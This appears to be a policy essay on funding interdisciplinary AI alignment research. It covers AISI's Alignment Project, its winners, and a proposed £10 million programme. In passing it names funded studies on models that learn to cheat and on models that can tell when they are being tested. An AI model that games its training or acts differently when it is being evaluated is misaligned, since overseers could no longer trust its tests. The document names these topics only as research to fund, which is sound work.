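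Researchers had six weeks to send AISI's Alignment Project a short expression of interest. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* then gave shortlisted applicants four weeks to write a full proposal with a "research sponsor", an expert who advised them on the question, method and budget. AISI kept sponsors off the panel that judged the proposals. Sandpits would benefit from the same rule, since their mentors often coach teams and then rank them.

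AISI did not require mixed teams. Its guidance encourages interdisciplinary collaboration "where applicable", as one point under the heading of innovation. AISI confirmed in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that one or two people could apply and that it had no preference for larger teams. Six weeks is also very little time for an economist to find an engineer, so most of the mixed teams that applied had probably formed already.

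The fund took applications in stages but did not use stages to decide how much to award. AISI paid winners monthly in arrears as they met milestones, which is a way to check on projects rather than to choose which ones deserve more money. There was a small exception in Canada, one of the fund's partners. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, reported that two of its statisticians would each get $165,000 for a year, with an option to extend for another.

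Some of the smaller rules worked against newcomers. AISI did not fund training, because it expected teams to have the skills already, and career changers with no record in the field were less likely to win. The lead applicant's university received all the money and passed on the collaborators' share, so if an engineer led the project, the engineer's university controlled the grant money for a philosopher at another university. The funding agreement ended if the lead applicant changed university, a real risk for somebody on a short contract.

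AISI did more to help outsiders find a suitable problem. It arranged its research questions by discipline and advised readers to skip to their own discipline, so an economist could start with questions in economics. This should matter a good deal if Myers is right that scientists mostly answer calls close to their past work. But the arrangement gives the economist no particular reason to talk to a psychologist.

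### Who won

Nine of the 60 projects give a rough picture. AISI described three of them, and the winners' own institutions announced the other six.

| Project | Led by | Field |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system designed to be safe and open to inspection | LawZero, a non-profit | Computer science |
| Rules and incentives for controlling AI | Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris | Economics |
| Making the results of training predictable | Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli | Physics, machine learning |
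| Misalignment and trust between people and AI | Alex Smolin and Piotr Dworczak | Economics |
| A mathematical model of misalignment | Ben Van Roy | Engineering |
| Data needed to learn honest human preferences | John Duchi | Statistics, engineering |
| Correcting models that learn to cheat | Linglong Kong | Statistics |
| Measuring rare failures | Bei Jiang | Statistics |
| Whether models can tell that they are being tested | Three researchers at the ELLIS Institute | Machine learning |

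The Toulouse School of Economics announced Smolin's project in *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026), and Stanford MS&E announced Van Roy's and Duchi's projects in *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. Economists lead two of the nine projects. None of the announcements mentions a psychologist or a philosopher, and neither economics project lists an engineer as a partner.

These nine projects aren't a random sample. AISI chose three of them to show the range of its portfolio, and the other six come from places that publicise their grants. AISI also counts cognitive science among the fields it funded, so at least one of the other 51 projects must involve it. A funder planning a similar call could use AISI's published list of winners to classify all 60 in a day or two. On this partial evidence, the call seems to have attracted social scientists whose existing tools fitted the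 problem and who could work without an engineer.

The fund's advisers lean the same way. AISI lists seven, of whom one holds a post in psychology and none in economics or philosophy.

### What came next

When AISI announced the awards, the UK government promised a second round for the summer of 2026 in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By August, AISI had changed the notice in *The Alignment Project* to say that a similar programme in 2026 was now unlikely, although it expected to run other academic grant programmes. Anyone who had spent the spring building a team for the second round had to look for funding elsewhere.

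AISI has also made smaller awards. Its *Strengthening AI resilience* announced 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 for protecting infrastructure and society from AI risks, and its *Grants* lists cooperation between disciplines among the scheme's aims. However, the scheme covers the wider effects of AI rather than alignment.

Other funders have also made calls that reach outsiders. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, which closed in October 2026, offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China can help make AI safe. The foundation invited writers and conveners as well as researchers, and expected the first application to take less than an hour. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes fellows from several disciplines who spent January to April on supervised projects in AI governance, some on subjects entirely new to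 them. Both programmes suit political scientists and lawyers better than people who want to change how engineers train models.

Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) shows the opposite bias. The company offered up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on models that anyone can download, but credits are useful only to people who already know how to train a model or have a partner who does.

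### A £10 million programme

Suppose a funder has £10 million and five years. The sums below are assumptions, and the last column gives a judgement of the evidence behind each line.

| Line | Number and size | Total | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry fellowships | 20 at £75,000 | £1.5m | Weak |
| Workshops | 3 at £150,000 | £0.45m | Fairly good on who teams up, almost none on what lasts |
| Seed grants | 30 at £60,000 | £1.8m | Weak for academics, better for firms |
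| Follow-on grants | 8 at £600,000 | £4.8m | Mixed |
| Bridging posts | About 18 half-years | £0.9m | None |
| Evaluation | Ten years of tracking | £0.55m | Strong on method, but the samples are small |

The budget leaves out the funder's own staff. Two people at £60,000 a year would add £600,000.

The timetable is tight. After six months of preparation, the funder holds the three workshops in months 7 to 9. Seed applications close in month 13, which gives people who met at a workshop at least four months to agree on a question. The seed grants run from month 15 to month 30. The panel picks the follow-on teams in month 27, and their grants run from month 30 to month 60. If the funder held one workshop a year instead, it could learn from each before planning the next, but teams from the third would have almost no time left for a follow-on grant.

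A £72,000 fellowship could pay for an experienced researcher who costs £90,000 a year to spend two days a week on alignment for two years. Someone without a permanent job could instead take the money as a full year's salary and spend the rest on training. The pivot penalty is the reason for offering a part-time version, but it doesn't show that fellowships help, and no study seems to have compared alignment fellows with similar people who missed a place. With 40 suitable applicants, the funder could allocate the 20 places by lottery. It could then detect a rise from 20% to 60% in the share of people working with someone from another discipline two years later, but not a much smaller one.

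Each workshop would bring together 12 engineers and 12 people from other disciplines who are all interested in the same problem. The limit of one problem per workshop is based on the Harvard experiment. Participants would talk in assigned small groups, as they do at Scialog. Scialog's results are the best evidence for any part of the plan. Travel, rooms and food might cost £70,000, and a director and facilitators £45,000. The remaining £35,000 of the £150,000 budget would pay for childcare and for teams to meet again afterwards.

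**Seed grants.** Each grant would pay two partners for one day a week for 15 months (£45,000) and leave £15,000 for other costs. Every team would need at least one engineer and one social scientist or philosopher, and the funder would reserve half the awards for teams in which the two had never published together. The call has to be open to people who weren't at a workshop, because the 72 participants could form at most 36 pairs, and with 30 grants most of those pairs would win.

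The best evidence for small first awards comes from Howell's study of firms, so the funder should try to gather evidence on academic teams too. If reviewers approve 60 teams and the funder picks 30 of them by lottery, comparing the two groups would detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 30% to about 64% in the share of teams still working together. The lottery is still worth running if another funder records the same outcome, because the results could be combined.

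A follow-on grant of £600,000 can pay for three partners to work two days a week each, and a postdoc to work full-time, for two and a half years. Their time costs £420,000, which leaves £180,000 for computing and experiments. The grant comes to £240,000 a year, close to what the average Alignment Project award would provide each year if spread over two years.

This is nearly half the budget, and the case for it depends on how well the panel picks teams. The seed and follow-on money together would pay for 11 full grants straight away. If a quarter of new teams would do good work, the funder could expect 2.75 good projects from them. Eight follow-on grants would beat that only if more than about a third of the teams the panel picks are good. Choosing at random would give a quarter, so the panel needs to do somewhat better than chance, which seems reasonable to hope for after a year of watching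 the teams. Howell's result for second awards is a reason for doubt, though a weaker one for academic teams than for firms.

**Bridging posts** cost £48,000 a team for six months, so £0.9 million covers about 18 teams. Up to ten could be seed teams that have applied for funding elsewhere, and the other eight could be the follow-on teams when their grants end. This is the first line to cut if the budget shrinks.

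The evaluation needs a half-time researcher, who costs about £30,000 a year. The follow-on grants end in year five, so checking the results three to five years later means employing the researcher until year ten, for a total of £300,000. The other £250,000 of the evaluation budget would pay for questionnaires, for experts to read what funded and unfunded teams produced, and for a second panel to make its own choices in month 27, which would not be acted on. The funder should give the money to a university at the start.

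### What happens to the 30 seed teams

At Michigan, about one project in seven had won outside money after two years. At that rate, about four of the 30 seed teams would do so. Chance would usually put the number between two and seven, so three or six would be weak evidence that the programme was doing worse or better than Michigan's.

Even the estimate that four of the 30 collaborations would win outside funding may be optimistic. A Michigan doctor with good first results could apply to the NIH, which has supported medical research for decades. A philosopher and an engineer working on alignment have fewer funders to apply to, and the most obvious one rejected 12 of every 13 applications and then closed. This is the main reason the plan includes follow-on grants. Without them, about 26 of the collaborations would have nowhere to apply except funders whose reviewers turn mixed teams down.

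With them, eight teams continue on the programme's money. A few others may win grants elsewhere, and perhaps 18 to 20 will stop. Stopping isn't always a failure, since some teams will have found out for £60,000 that they had no common question.

### Whether five years is too long

Some researchers expect AI systems to do most research themselves within a few years. If they are right, a programme whose largest grants end in year five is badly timed. When AISI launched the Alignment Project, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* quoted Geoffrey Irving's warning that progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough relative to the rapid pace of AI development". AISI recommended projects of six to 24 months, and only four to six months for those it funded directly.

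If the research stopped mattering after month 36, the programme would have spent a little over £5 million by then. It would have 20 fellows who had finished their two years, the results of 30 seed projects, and eight large projects that were six months old, but most of what the funder wanted would not exist yet.

The objection is strongest against the fellowships, because of the pivot penalty. It is weaker against seed grants to people whose work already fits, since they could run a useful experiment in the first year.

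Staging also limits the damage, because the £5.7 million for follow-on and bridging money is still uncommitted in month 27 and the funder can spend it on something faster. This works only if the funder decides in advance what would change its mind, since staff who have spent two years on the original plan will otherwise probably find reasons to continue with it. For instance, the funder might commit to making 12-month grants if AI systems can, by month 27, design and run a typical seed project's experiment without help.

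The effect of better AI on mixed teams is hard to predict. A psychologist who can ask an AI system to write the training code needs an engineer less, which weakens the case for paying both. But if AI takes over the engineering first, people may be left with questions about human behaviour, such as what users want and whether a human judge can tell when an AI system is misleading them. A funder that thinks this likely should favour projects about human judgement over projects tied to one current model, which will be out of date before the paper is published.

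### Whether technical staff would do more

The other objection is that an alignment funder should pay for more technical researchers instead. One Alignment Project award to the ELLIS Institute does this, paying five researchers to work full time for two years on whether AI models can detect that they are being tested (ELLIS Institute, 2026).

If a researcher costs £90,000 a year and a purely technical programme spends a fifth of its money on computing, £10 million buys that programme about 89 years of engineers' time. The same money buys the mixed programme about 88 years of research time, but only about 32 of those are engineers'. The funder therefore gives up roughly 57 years of engineering for 56 years of work by psychologists, philosophers and other outsiders. If engineers cost more than philosophers, as they probably do when AI companies are competing to hire them, the funder gives up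 less engineering time for the same amount of outside work.

An engineer already in the field is productive from the first week, while an outsider has to learn the subject. Good technical projects also lacked funding. AISI turned down 41 of the proposals it had shortlisted, and £10 million would have paid for 22 of them at the average award. Some had flaws that the panel found at the last stage, but it is unlikely that all of them did.

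The main counterargument is that many funders and companies already pay for technical staff. According to Transformer, Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest philanthropic funder, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in the year before the Alignment Project launched. The Alignment Project has since added £27 million, much of it for technical work, judging by the nine projects above. Another £10 million for technical work would go to the next-best engineers, whom other funders might support anyway. Few funders pay for joint work with psychologists and philosophers, so the best of those projects may still be unfunded.

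Gates's view that social scientists interested in alignment should mostly learn to do technical work doesn't clearly support either side, because the fellowships would pay for that training. No study directly compares the two uses of money. The choice depends on the problem. If the funder cares most about proving that a training method is safe, it should hire mathematicians and engineers. If it cares about whether people can supervise systems that know more than they do, the work will require psychology experiments, which a team of engineers alone will run badly.

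The funder could also test the objection inside the programme. In month 27 the panel could read the seed teams' proposals alongside a dozen purely technical ones of the same cost, and fund the best eight overall. This is fair only if the panel has members from both sides. If it picked seven technical projects, the seed teams' proposals might have been weaker, or the panel might have favoured technical work. The second panel's choices would help the funder tell which.

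### With two years or £1 million

A funder with £10 million but only two years should not try to bring in newcomers or award grants in stages. Even the Alignment Project, which moved quickly, allowed 16 weeks between opening and the last date for decisions. Two rounds of that length, with a year of seed funding between them, would take 84 of the 104 weeks.

The table shows how the money could move, and what is left of the plan with £1 million.

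| | £10 million, two years | £1 million, three years |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | £0.1m, online | £0.02m, one evening |
| Bringing people in | £0.9m, ten one-year secondments | £0.06m, one part-time coordinator |
| First grants | £8m, 20 at £400,000 | £0.72m, 12 at £60,000 |
| Later money | £0.6m to extend the best projects | £0.15m, two extensions |
| Evaluation | £0.4m | £0.05m |

In the two-year version, the funder publishes its questions and a list of interested people on the first day, holds an online meeting with assigned small groups in month 2, and starts 18-month grants in month 6. The grants should go to people who already work together, which is safer in so short a time but means the programme starts few new partnerships. Grants should also pay for people the team already employs. Applicants to the Alignment Project complained that they had no time to recruit when grants had to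 start within two weeks of a decision, and AISI had to let them build hiring into their timetables.

The secondments replace the fellowships, and each sends a social scientist or philosopher to work full time for a year in an existing technical team. The funder uses the six-month check on each partner to move money away from teams that aren't working together. The funder can't learn in two years whether the collaborations last, so most of the evaluation money pays for later checks.

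A funder with £1 million would do better to make twelve seed grants than one £600,000 follow-on grant, which would spend most of the budget on a single team. At Michigan's rate, about two of the twelve teams would win outside money, and there is roughly a one-in-six chance that none would. A small funder should therefore find a larger one before it opens its call, and ask whether the best teams could go straight to the full-proposal stage of the larger funder's next competition.

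The funder could instead spend the £1 million on adding people to technical projects that already have money. At £72,000 each, it could pay for 13 social scientists or philosophers to work two days a week for two years. The Alignment Project's winners would be natural hosts. Psychologists have long had to deal with participants who guess what an experiment is for and change their behaviour, which is close to the problem the ELLIS team is studying in AI models. Duchi's team needs data on honest preferences, and survey researchers know a good deal about why people misreport what they want.

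Someone who joins after the engineers have designed the project may end up just commenting on it. The funder can reduce this risk by paying only for a new experiment that both sides design together, and by sending the money to the newcomer's own department. Nobody has tested this arrangement either, but the engineers, computing and research question are already in place, and the first results could arrive within a year.
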